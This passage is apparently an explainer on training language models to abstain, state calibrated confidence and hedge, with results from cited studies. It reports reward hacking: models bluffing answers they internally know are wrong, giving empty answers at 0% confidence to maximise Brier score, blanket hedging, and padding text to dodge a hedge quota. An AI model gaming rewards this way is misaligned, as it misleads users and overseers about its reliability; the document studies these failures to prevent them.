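The collapsed models still represented the correct answer internally. The researchers had fitted a simple classifier to tell from the starting model's activations whether a goal followed. After the collapse, the same classifier still ranked a goal that followed above one that didn't in 92–99% of random pairs, so "bluffing" is a reasonable description.

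### The early dip and the ceiling

The simple rule considers only the cases where the unchecked claim is false. A training set also contains correct programs, for which "correct" is the right verdict. Training on those makes the model say "correct" more often in general, including about buggy programs. At the start, honesty therefore rises only if

pr/b > 1 + κ,

where κ (kappa) measures this spillover. (Strictly, p here gives more weight to programs on which the model still gives both verdicts.) As the model learns to recognize correct programs, κ shrinks and the threshold returns to 1.

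A run between the two thresholds first gets worse, then improves. On code, where 1 + κ started at about 2.1, a 3-billion-parameter coding model at pr/b = 1.25 went from catching 66% of bugs to catching none by step 30, then recovered to 39% by step 100. On the easier logic task, the dip at the same ratio was much smaller, from 99% to between 91% and 94%.

Removing the correct programs from training eliminated the dip, and the coding model caught 92% of bugs by step 10. But by step 30, it was calling every correct program buggy.

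Rewarding bug-finding too heavily causes a milder form of the same problem, because the spillover also works in the other direction. The researchers estimated that above about pr/b = 2.2, training would make the models call correct programs buggy more often.

| pr/b | Coding model: bugs caught | Coding model: correct programs accepted | Phi-3.5-mini: bugs caught | Phi-3.5-mini: correct programs accepted |
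|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

The ratio of 2 gives the best balance, but the gain is small. Averaged across each model's two columns, accuracy rose from 73% to 76.5% for the coding model and from 69.5% to 72% for Phi. At a ratio of 3, the coding model caught nearly every bug but did worse than before training. Each model had one run per ratio, and the Phi run at 1.25 lasted 200 steps instead of 100.

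### Grade-school mathematics at two penalties

Bottman and Oblomkov's abstention runs used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model started at 70% accuracy, which put the critical penalty at 2.34.

At 1.25 times this penalty, answering is worthwhile only if at least 75% of answers are right. The model's accuracy started below that level but passed it within 40 steps, and after 100 steps the model was still answering 94% of problems. It abstained on 11% of the problems it had often got wrong before training and on 1% of the rest.

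At four times the critical penalty, the required accuracy is 90%. Accuracy on the answered training problems peaked at 80% in one run and 77% in the other. Both models then came to abstain on at least 99% of problems, including every one that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts.

The accuracy gain at the lower penalty probably came from learning rather than from skipping hard problems, because accuracy also rose to about 79% at a quarter of the critical penalty, where the model abstained on at most 3% of problems. But the researchers didn't run a random-pay control for abstention, so the evidence for a race is weaker here than in the logic task.

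### Start generous, then cut

If a model's success rate rises during training, it can later train without collapsing on payoffs that would have made it collapse at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest training first with pr/b above 1, measuring the improved success rate, and cutting r to the target level once pr/b would remain above 1 there.

On the harder logic task, the model was first trained with rewards only for valid proofs and lists, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. It was then trained with payoffs that gave the original model a ratio of 0.92 but the improved one a ratio of 1.07. In three runs, honesty never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%. In models trained with those payoffs from the beginning, honesty fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%.

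Checking attempts matters as well as rewarding them generously. On the easier task, a generous phase with checked attempts raised the success rate to 0.87, and honesty stayed at 89% or more after the cut. After a generous phase with random rewards, the success rate was still 0.76, and honesty dropped to 29% before recovering to 83%.

For abstention, the equivalent is to start with a low penalty and raise it later. None of these studies tested this directly, but the GSM8K results suggest how high the penalty could go. An accuracy of 79% supports a penalty of up to 0.79/0.21 ≈ 3.8, which is above the original limit of 2.34 but well below the 9.4 that caused the collapse.

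The starting penalty still has to be high enough that the model keeps abstaining occasionally. Otherwise it may permanently stop saying "I don't know", as one of Gao and colleagues' models did.

### Why penalty training often works

Many of the successful runs avoided at least one cause of collapse. Mohamadi and colleagues didn't divide by the standard deviation, so their penalties kept their intended size. Their mathematics model was also accurate enough to gain points by answering every question at penalties up to 5. The recovery of their λ = 10 model on easy logic puzzles resembles the recoveries in some of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs. Improving answers could explain their model's recovery, but only a control with random rewards could confirm that.

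TruthRL and *TIAR* used a penalty of 1, so the loss of scale under GRPO left their 50% threshold unchanged. Che and colleagues also suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on those training sets. TruthRL's test results make this doubtful. Without retrieval, its Llama model was wrong more often than right before training, yet still answered about half of the questions afterwards. A full language model may be better at separating easy questions from hard ones than the simple mechanism in the mathematical analysis, though one of Gao and colleagues' runs with the same reward did collapse.

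Stronger models may also meet the first condition if the questions are hard enough. Che and colleagues point to AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts a point for each error. At its launch in November 2025, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero. If a model scores below zero, training it on such questions with a one-point penalty for errors would initially push it towards abstaining on everything, under some assumptions about how models decide to abstain. Developers can reduce this risk by including enough questions that the model can answer.

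### Warning signs during training

Mean reward alone is a poor guide because, when answering loses points on average, mean reward rises as the model abstains more, even if it abstains at random. The table shows this for a mix of questions like the one in Che and colleagues' test. The penalty is 4.5, and the model is 25% accurate on 80% of the questions and 95% accurate on the other 20%.

| What the model does | Coverage | Mean reward per question |
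|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | −2.36 |
| Answers a random half | 50% | −1.18 |
| Answers a random 1% | 1% | −0.02 |
| Answers only the easy questions | 20% | +0.15 |

If mean reward rises towards zero and levels off there while coverage keeps falling, that is a sign that the model is collapsing into blanket abstention. A model that has learned which questions to answer should end up with a mean reward above zero.

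A penalty normally lowers coverage overall, so it is more useful to track coverage on questions that the starting model almost always got right. A few hundred of these, kept out of training, are enough to reveal a large drop. If coverage on them falls, the developer can force the model to answer and see whether its answers are still correct. In Che and colleagues' runs, this check would have revealed the problem by step 10.

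It also helps to log the share of groups in which every reply is an abstention. With standard GRPO, if groups average fewer than about one answer each, the penalty probably acts as if it were 1, and raising λ further will have little effect.

Accuracy on the answered questions shows whether the model is likely to recover. If this accuracy is close to λ/(1 + λ) and rising while answers are still common, the model may recover without any change. If answers are disappearing and accuracy is far below that level, as in the GSM8K runs at four times the critical penalty, lowering λ is safer than waiting. Early results can be misleading, since the two checked runs at pr/b = 0.93 looked alike until step 30 but ended at 76% and 35%.

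For tasks where the model can bluff, the log should include errors in both directions. At pr/b = 3, the share of bugs the coding model caught rose to 93%, but it also rejected more than half of the correct programs, which the bug results alone did not show.

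## Rewarding stated confidence instead of abstention

A developer can also leave "I don't know" out of training. The model answers every question and states the probability that its answer is right, such as "1912, 70%". The grader rewards correct answers and accurate probabilities. The abstention rule applies only when people use the model. If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ = 3, software around the model shows answers with a stated confidence above 75% and replaces the rest with "I don't know".

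One model can then work for every penalty, because changing λ only moves the threshold. Training also can't teach the model to always abstain, since it has no way to abstain. But the stated probabilities have to be accurate, especially near the threshold.

### The Brier score

The usual reward for a stated probability is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts. Let s be the stated confidence, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the form used here, where higher is better, the score is

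1 − (Y − s)².

An answer stated with 70% confidence earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if it is right and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if it is wrong.

If the answer has probability q of being right, the average score is

1 − q(1 − s)² − (1 − q)s² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (s − q)².

Only the last term depends on s, and it is zero when s = q. Stating the true probability therefore gives the highest average score, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

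Some natural-looking alternatives lack this property. If the score were 1 − |Y − s|, without the square, the average at q = 0.3 would be 0.7 − 0.4s, which is highest at s = 0. A model trained on this score would learn to state only 0% or 100%.

The Brier score also trains the model to predict the grader's verdict, which may differ from the truth. If the grader passes every right answer and half of all wrong ones, an answer that is 40% likely to be right passes 70% of the time. The model then gets the highest expected reward by stating 70% confidence.

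### Why correctness needs its own reward

If a model has probability q of being right and honestly reports q as its confidence, its average Brier score is 1 − q(1 − q), where higher is better. At a 30% chance of being right, that is 0.79. But the model could score 1 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Whenever q is below 50%, a small drop in accuracy raises the average score.

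In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they had already trained to answer correctly and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to zero. When they applied the updates only to the text in which the model assessed and stated its confidence, accuracy stayed at 62%.

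Another fix is to add α points for a right answer. The average reward for an honest report is then αq + 1 − q(1 − q).

| Chance of being right | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

At α = 1, a more accurate answer always earns more, but the gain is tiny on the hardest questions. Raising the chance of being right from 0% to 10% adds 0.01 points, compared with 0.11 at α = 2. If the model states 0% confidence, a wrong answer earns 1 point and a right one earns α, so at α = 1 the model gains nothing from being right until its stated confidence rises. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a value above 1.

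The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, and for any finite α there are questions where a deliberately wrong answer scores better than an honest attempt. With α = 1, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated at 30% confidence, loses 0.31 points on average, while a certainly wrong answer stated at 0% loses nothing.

Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which the model had to predict which of five options would come up next. It could also answer "−1" with 0% confidence. With the logarithmic score, the model answered "−1" almost every time, while with the Brier score it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. This didn't happen on ordinary factual questions, where the logarithmic version's accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement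 learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends the theory to correctness rewards that vary with the stated confidence, and notes that the earlier work found no clear gaming on practical datasets.

### Accuracy and calibration with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A right answer earns 1 − (1 − s)² and a wrong one earns −s². This is the α = 1 reward minus a constant, so the advantages are the same.

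The researchers used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Each model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. One model trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Another model trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

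The table compares RLCR with a binary reward for correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. Ranking accuracy (usually called AUROC) is the probability that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance.

| Test questions | Training | Right | Calibration error (points) | Ranking accuracy |
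|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 53 | 54% |
| | Binary | 63.0% | 37 | 50% |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 69% |
| Six other sets, after training on HotpotQA | None | 53.3% | 40 | 54% |
| | Binary | 53.9% | 46 | 50% |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 21 | 68% |
| Three mathematics sets | None | 56.1% | 39 | 56% |
| | Binary | 72.9% | 26 | 47% |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 10 | 67% |
| Five other sets, after training on mathematics | None | 47.8% | 45 | 53% |
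| | Binary | 52.5% | 49 | 52% |
| | RLCR | 50.9% | 25 | 60% |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point on the kinds of questions used in training and greatly improved calibration. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model's stated confidence was still off by more than 20 points on average, which is a serious problem if the deployment threshold is 90%.

Isha Puri, one of the lead researchers, said in MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026) that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The table supports this for unfamiliar questions, but on the training tasks, calibration error fell under the binary reward too, as accuracy rose closer to the model's very high stated confidence.

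A low calibration error isn't enough. A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence has no calibration error, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the binary-reward model looked misleadingly well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it stated 85–100% confidence on nearly everything and its accuracy there happened to be about 90%.

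Most of the improvement in calibration came from RLCR's reward. Asking the binary-reward model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points. Without the written analysis, the RLCR model had an error of 9 points and used fewer than half as many tokens. The benefit also varied between models. Compared with the binary reward, RLCR reduced the error on HotpotQA from 38 to 9 points for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, but only from 36 to 23 for Qwen3-8B.

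Damani and colleagues also estimated confidence with a separate classifier, trained to predict whether the binary-reward model's answers were right. On mathematics, it matched RLCR's calibration error and had a higher ranking accuracy (78% against 67%), but it did worse on unfamiliar questions and required running a second large model. Fine-tuning on 500 written uncertainty analyses before RLCR also raised the ranking accuracy to 78%, but the resulting model's accuracy on non-mathematical questions fell to 43.8%, partly because it put arbitrary numbers in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt brought it back to 49.8%.

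Later work has kept the Brier score but changed where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence stated during a model's reasoning as well as the figure given with its answer.

### Confidence training on the mix that caused a collapse

Che and colleagues tried a confidence reward with α = 2 on the same mix of questions that had made their 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering. They applied the threshold only when measuring coverage. Across three runs, coverage rose from 47% to 78–81% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The mean squared error of the reported confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22.

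The collapse didn't recur because every reply now contained an answer and earned a reward that depended on whether the answer was right. The gradient on the stated confidence s is 2(q − s), where q is the probability that the answer is right, so it stays large when s is far from q. If the model reports 0% confidence in an answer that is 90% likely to be right, the gradient is 1.8. In abstention training, the gradient would be close to zero if the model almost never answered.

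The coverage figures come from easy questions that the model could get right more than 90% of the time, so about a fifth of these easy questions still fell below the threshold. Che and colleagues blame the component that produced the confidence, a small linear layer that calculated a number from the model's internal state after it read the question, instead of having the model write one. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model did much better, ending with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

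If a model almost always wrote "0%" as its confidence, it would rarely sample a higher number, and the training signal would fade much as it does in abstention training. Che and colleagues expect this to be rare because language models usually start out overconfident.

A developer should score the full range of confidence, even if the product will use only one threshold. In a simulation with a 75% threshold, every report below 75% was given the same score, so training stopped lowering overconfident reports once they reached the threshold. Some settled at 74.99%. With a stronger anchor they settled just above 75%, and the model gave answers that it should have withheld.

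### Penalties in training or thresholds at use

Che and colleagues conclude that penalties for errors should be applied at deployment. Mohamadi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion on MATH. They trained one 4-billion-parameter model with an RLCR-style reward, applied the threshold for each penalty afterwards, and compared it with the separate models they had trained at each penalty. The last two columns show each approach's score per 100 questions, after deducting λ points for every wrong answer.

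| Penalty λ | Threshold | Confidence model: right | Confidence model: abstained | Confidence model: wrong | Score, confidence model | Score, penalty-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.7% | 0% | 11.3% | 89 | 88 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.3% | 5.3% | 7.4% | 80 | 81 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 69 | 74 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9% | 13.3% | 5.8% | 52 | 56 |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7% | 54.7% | 2.6% | 17 | 35 |

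The confidence model behaved almost identically at thresholds of 67% and 83%, then abstained on another 41% of questions when the threshold rose to 91%. So it hardly ever stated a confidence between 67% and 83%, but very often stated one between 83% and 91%. Such coarse confidence estimates make it hard to set a threshold precisely.

Some of the loss at λ = 10 came from miscalibration. The answers dropped when the cut-off rose from 83% to 91% were right about 92% of the time, just often enough to be worth giving at that penalty. Keeping the cut-off at 83% would have raised the confidence model's score from about 17 to 23 points per 100 questions. The penalty-trained model scored about 35, so better calibration at the cut-off would have closed only about a third of the gap.

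Mohamadi and colleagues agree that perfectly calibrated confidence would lead to the same decisions as an ideal penalty-trained model. They suggest that training with penalties works better in practice because the model must learn only one decision, whereas a confidence model must learn an accurate probability for every answer.

A short calculation supports this explanation. Go back to the scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Suppose the model states s, and the grader then draws t at random between 0 and 1. If s is above t, the answer counts. Otherwise the model gets t. Averaged over all values of t, the reward is

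s + (1 − s²)/2 for a right answer, and (1 − s²)/2 for a wrong one.

Doubling these gives 1 + 2s − s² and 1 − s², which are the combined rewards at α = 1. RLCR is therefore equivalent to training for every threshold from 0% to 100% with equal weight on each. Training at λ = 10 targets only the 91% threshold, while just 9% of RLCR's range lies above that point.

Small errors in stated confidence near a high threshold can therefore have little effect on the training reward but a large effect on the score in use. If an answer is 95% likely to be right and the model states 85%, the Brier score falls by an average of 0.01. At λ = 10, stating 85% causes the software to withhold an answer worth 0.95 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.45 points on average.

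The two studies also tested very different conditions:

| | Mohamadi and colleagues | Che and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Competition mathematics, about 89% right when answering everything | Short factual questions, 80% of them hard for the model |
| Answering everything | Gains points up to λ = 5 | Loses about 2.4 points per question at λ = 4.5 |
| Source of the confidence | A number the model writes | A linear layer reading its internal state |
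| Penalty-trained comparison | A separate, successfully trained model for each λ | A model that had stopped answering |

The results are compatible because Mohamadi and colleagues compared confidence training with penalty training that had worked, while Che and colleagues compared it with penalty training that had failed. Neither study shows how well stated confidence would work on the mix that caused the collapse.

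For a single fixed penalty, a developer could first check whether the model would gain points by answering every training question. If it would, direct penalties are reasonable and may give better results when errors are heavily penalized. If it would lose points, or if different users need different thresholds, confidence training is safer. At λ = 1, the two methods differed by only 1.5 points per 100 questions on the MATH test, and confidence training needed one model instead of five.

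Damani and colleagues' comparison of RLCR with abstention training doesn't show which is better. They trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 31 points, compared with 3 for RLCR. But abstention training had never rewarded stated probabilities, and the test didn't measure how well the model chose which questions to answer.

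### What a stated confidence measures

Thresholding works only if stated confidence reflects the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that ready-made models' stated confidence is more closely related to whether they will stand by an answer than to whether the answer is correct.

Each of eight models first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told it could later abstain. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran found that the confidence rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with ranking accuracy on average 16 percentage points higher across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt.

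This could simply mean that the models abstain when their confidence is low, even if that confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness. To check, Kumaran used the probabilities that four of the models assigned to the multiple-choice options. These predicted correctness better than the stated confidence did and predicted the later choice about as well as it did. After Kumaran removed the part of the stated confidence that the option probabilities explained, the remainder still predicted the choice to abstain (a median ranking accuracy of 64%) but not correctness (49%).

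The models' internal states were consistent with this. In Gemma 4, a simple classifier applied to these states just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted with 94% ranking accuracy whether the model would later abstain. A similar classifier predicted whether the answer was correct with only about 66% ranking accuracy.

For models that reason at length before answering, stated confidence predicted correctness better than option probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons, probably because much of the uncertainty lies in the reasoning rather than in the final token.

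Kumaran didn't test models trained with a Brier reward, which directly penalizes any gap between confidence and correctness. RLCR improved ranking accuracy from 54% to 69% on HotpotQA, which suggests that such training can make a written confidence more informative. But at 69%, many wrong answers still get higher confidence than right ones. So before relying on a confidence threshold, a developer should test labelled questions from the intended use to see how often answers just above the threshold are right, and move it if the stated confidences are too high or too low.

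## Deciding what a hedged answer earns

In ordinary replies, models usually express doubt in words such as "possibly 1912" rather than in percentages. Rewards of 1, 0 and −λ don't cover such hedges. If a developer doesn't set a rule, the score depends on how the grader tends to treat hedges, and several studies have found that graders mark hedged answers down even when the answers are correct.

### The arithmetic of hedging

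These calculations are illustrations, not experimental results, and assume a perfect grader. If an answer has probability q of being right, committing to it earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, and abstaining earns 0.

Suppose first that a hedged answer always earns h points, right or wrong. Hedging beats committing when h > q − λ(1 − q), which gives

q < (h + λ)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1 and h = 0.5, the model does best by hedging whenever it is less than 75% sure. It never abstains, because a hedge earns more than 0. It also has no reason to hedge with its best guess, since "possibly 1066" earns as much as "possibly 1912".

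A more generous rule gives a hedged answer full credit when it is right and deducts nothing when it is wrong. The hedge earns q on average, which is λ(1 − q) more than committing. Hedging never scores lower on average than committing or abstaining, so the model can avoid the penalty by putting "possibly" in front of every answer.

The harshest rule counts every hedge as wrong, so a hedge loses λ points even if it contains the right answer. Hedging disappears and the answering threshold returns to λ/(1 + λ), but readers can no longer tell an answer that barely passed the threshold from one that is almost certain.

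To keep hedges for the cases in between, a developer can lower the stakes for them. Let a hedged answer earn c points if it is right and lose μ points if it is wrong. Hedging beats abstaining when

q > μ/(c + μ),

and committing beats hedging when

q > (λ − μ)/((1 − c) + (λ − μ)).

With λ = 6, c = 0.4 and μ = 0.6, these thresholds are 60% and 90%.

| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | "I don't know" | Best choice |
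|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.50 | −0.10 | 0 | Abstain |
| 75% | −0.75 | +0.15 | 0 | Hedge |
| 95% | +0.65 | +0.35 | 0 | Commit |

Hedging is the best choice for some values of q only if μ is less than cλ. The harsh grader invented for the World Cup question (λ = 1, c = 0.5, μ = 1) does not meet this condition, so a model trained with it would learn to stop hedging.

In the philosophical essay *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) suggests similar bands for a model's wording. The model would state an answer plainly above 90% confidence, qualify it between 60% and 80%, and put its doubt first below 60%. DeVilling points out that a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities can still mislead people if it words every answer as a certainty.

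Replies with several candidate answers need their own rule. If "X or Y" earns full credit whenever either is right, adding another candidate never lowers the score, so models learn to give longer lists. One remedy is to divide the credit by the number of candidates and deduct λ if none is right. Suppose λ = 3, X is 50% likely to be right and Y is 40% likely. X alone earns 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 on average, while "X or Y" earns 0.45 − 0.3 = +0.15. If Y is only 10% likely, "X or Y" earns 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9, and the model should abstain. The rule therefore favors giving two candidates when the model has narrowed the answer down to them, but not when the second is unlikely.

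### How LLM judges treat hedges

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a test called EMBER to find out whether hedging words change a judge's verdict. They took 2,000 answers to trivia and search questions, which people had already labelled right or wrong. Without changing the claim, they made two more versions of each answer, one with a phrase such as "I'm not sure" and one with a phrase such as "I am certain". Five judges saw the question, a reference answer and one version, and replied "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer was correct.

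The table shows the results for answers that GPT-4 had written.

| Judge | Right answers failed: plain | Right answers failed: hedged | Wrong answers passed: plain | Wrong answers passed: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0% | 52.2% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.2% | 8.2% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17.4% | 22.6% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 8.3% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
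| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 26.3% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Hedging made every judge harsher on both right and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favoured hedged answers, but their main results appear to swap its figures for right and wrong answers. The row above comes from their separate results for the two question sets, where GPT-4-turbo follows the same pattern as the other judges.

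These error rates are large enough to discourage hedging in training. Suppose GPT-4o is the grader, λ = 1, and an answer is 60% likely to be right. The plain version passes 63% of the time and scores +0.26 on average. The hedged version passes 49% of the time and scores −0.02, slightly less than "I don't know". The plain version scores better at every value of q, so this grader in effect applies a milder form of the rule that counts hedges as wrong, even though its prompt doesn't contain that rule.

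People were much less sensitive to the wording. Nine people graded 100 of the answers, with three people for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

Some of the hedging phrases, such as "I don't know", "seems unlikely" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", were odd choices because they can read as an abstention or even a denial when attached to an answer. That may account for some of the changed verdicts. The size of the effect also varied with the answers. When GPT-4o judged right answers from Newbing, Microsoft's search chatbot, hedging raised its false-reject rate by about 7 percentage points instead of 19.

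The bias also affects comparisons between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's replies won 58.6% of comparisons against GPT-3.5-turbo's. After the researchers added hedges only to GPT-4o's replies, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

Prompt changes didn't reliably help. Lee and colleagues warned Llama-3-70B that such phrases might be deceptive and, separately, asked it to reason before its verdict. They conclude that both methods made judges more robust, but this holds mainly when the judge chooses between two replies. Hedging normally lowered the judge's pass rate for GPT-4's correct answers by 3 points, compared with 4.3 points with the warning and 13.6 with reasoning.

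All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Larger judges generally changed fewer verdicts, but GPT-4o was far more sensitive than GPT-4-turbo on these questions, so a newer judge isn't necessarily less sensitive. A developer can test a judge by adding hedges to copies of a few hundred labelled answers and comparing its error rates on the plain and hedged versions.

### Reward models and confident wording

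A reward model usually has no reference answer to check against, so wording can affect the score more. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers in a standard set of preference comparisons. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one stated a confidence from 7 to 10 and the other from 0 to 3. The reward models they tested consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even for answers that people had originally rejected.

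Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a similar bias against verbal hedges in a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They asked for the capitals of various countries and scored only the opening phrase of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the usual formula for reward models, a gap of 5.89 points between two replies means a 99.7% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. But none of the replies named a city, so the test may exaggerate the effect on complete answers.

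The preference data behind that reward model showed a much weaker bias. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. This comparison did not control for content, so the hedged texts may also have been worse in other ways. The graders in EMBER checked answers against a reference instead of choosing the reply they liked better, which may be why hedges barely affected them.

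Graders can also over-reward replies that are vague without admitting doubt. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write vaguer versions of answers to 100 questions, mostly about language-processing research. They compared the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with the majority choice of three people. The reward models and the LLM judges both preferred the vague versions more often than people did, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

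An example of such vagueness is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health" in place of a specific claim about diabetes risk. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that graders may learn this preference because vague statements are harder to prove false. If a grader has both biases, a model can raise its score by replacing "I'm not sure, but it probably lowers the risk of diabetes" with "it supports overall health", which sounds more confident but tells the reader less.

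Developers can retrain a reward model to reduce these biases. Leng and colleagues attached random confidence scores to copies of good and bad answers, then fine-tuned a reward model to prefer the high-confidence copy of a good answer and the low-confidence copy of a bad one. On grade-school mathematics problems, a Llama model trained with the corrected reward model had 6.4 points lower calibration error and 2.7 points higher accuracy than one trained in the ordinary way. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a similar method for vagueness and four other biases, adding training pairs in which the biased version is marked as worse. The reward model's average disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

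Leng and colleagues also tried removing the confidence score from the reply before the reward model saw it. They then adjusted the reward using

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r̂ is the reward without the confidence score, r̄ is a running average of such rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A high confidence adds to the reward of an above-average answer and lowers the reward of a below-average one. This too reduced calibration error. But the formula is linear in s, so for any given answer the best report is 0% or 100%, the same flaw as in the confidence score without the square.

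### A quota for hedges

A developer can limit hedging directly when the grader is lenient towards it. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) does this for a model that writes long descriptions of images. An LLM judge compares each description with a reference description, checks the differences against the image and counts the errors. A description full of phrases such as "possibly red" or "red or brown" could avoid errors without describing much, so the method uses two safeguards.

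The judge's instructions deal with individual claims. Describing a car as "red or brown" is an error if the image clearly shows a red car, but acceptable if the image is too dark to tell.

The second safeguard is a multiplier that lowers the reward R for the whole description:

R × exp(−0.1 × max(0, n − n₀)).

Here n is the number of hedging phrases, which a program counts using a fixed list, and n₀ is the number allowed without penalty, which is one for every full 90 words. A 180-word description with five hedges is three over its limit, so the multiplier is e^−0.3 ≈ 0.74 and a reward of 0.80 falls to 0.59.

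The table compares training with and without the multiplier. The judge's instructions stayed the same.

| | Without multiplier | With multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging phrases per 100 words | 1.75 | 0.89 |
| False claims per image | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| Important facts missing per image | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Errors beyond those in the reference description | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The multiplier halved the rate of hedging, to just below the quota of about 1.1 per 100 words. The changes in false claims and missing facts were small and were measured on only 160 images. The last row, from a larger set of 3,000 images, shows a slight worsening, so the descriptions became more direct but not clearly more accurate.

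The program counts hedges without checking whether they are justified. "About 30 people" counts as a hedge even if nobody could count the crowd exactly, and a simple word search for "around" might also match "sitting around a table". *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that a model may learn to hedge in words the program misses. The quota also grows with length, so a model can add 90 words of padding to get another hedge without penalty.

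Developers need to change the formula before using it with negative rewards. Multiplying −1 by 0.74 gives −0.74, so extra hedges would reduce the penalty for a wrong answer. Subtracting a fixed amount for each excess hedge avoids this.

A quota makes the most sense when the model can usually find the answer, for example by looking at an image. When the model answers factual questions from memory, a developer may want it to hedge more on some topics than others, and a fixed quota would discourage that. A length penalty can also discourage justified hedges because they add words.

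### Hedges that help the reader

A hedge is useful when it helps readers see which answers to check. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a reader gains one point by relying on a right answer and loses three by relying on a wrong one. A reader who relies on every answer scores 70 − 90 = −20. If the model hedges on 30 answers, of which only 10 are right, the reader can skip those and score 60 − 30 = +30 on the rest. If it adds "I may be wrong" to all 100, the warning protects the model from blame but doesn't help the reader choose which answers to rely on.

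People use hedges well when the hedges are reliable. Zhou and colleagues had participants play a trivia game in which an AI system suggested answers. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and choosing to look up the answer earned nothing. When confident wording always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, participants made the correct choice 97% of the time.

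Too much confidence did more lasting harm than too much hedging. When five early answers in one version of the game were confident but wrong, players made the correct choice 86% of the time in the later rounds, even though the wording was reliable again. When the five early answers were hedged but right, players did badly at first but recovered to 98%. In a separate test, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on explicitly confident ones, so a model that never hedges sounds certain about everything.

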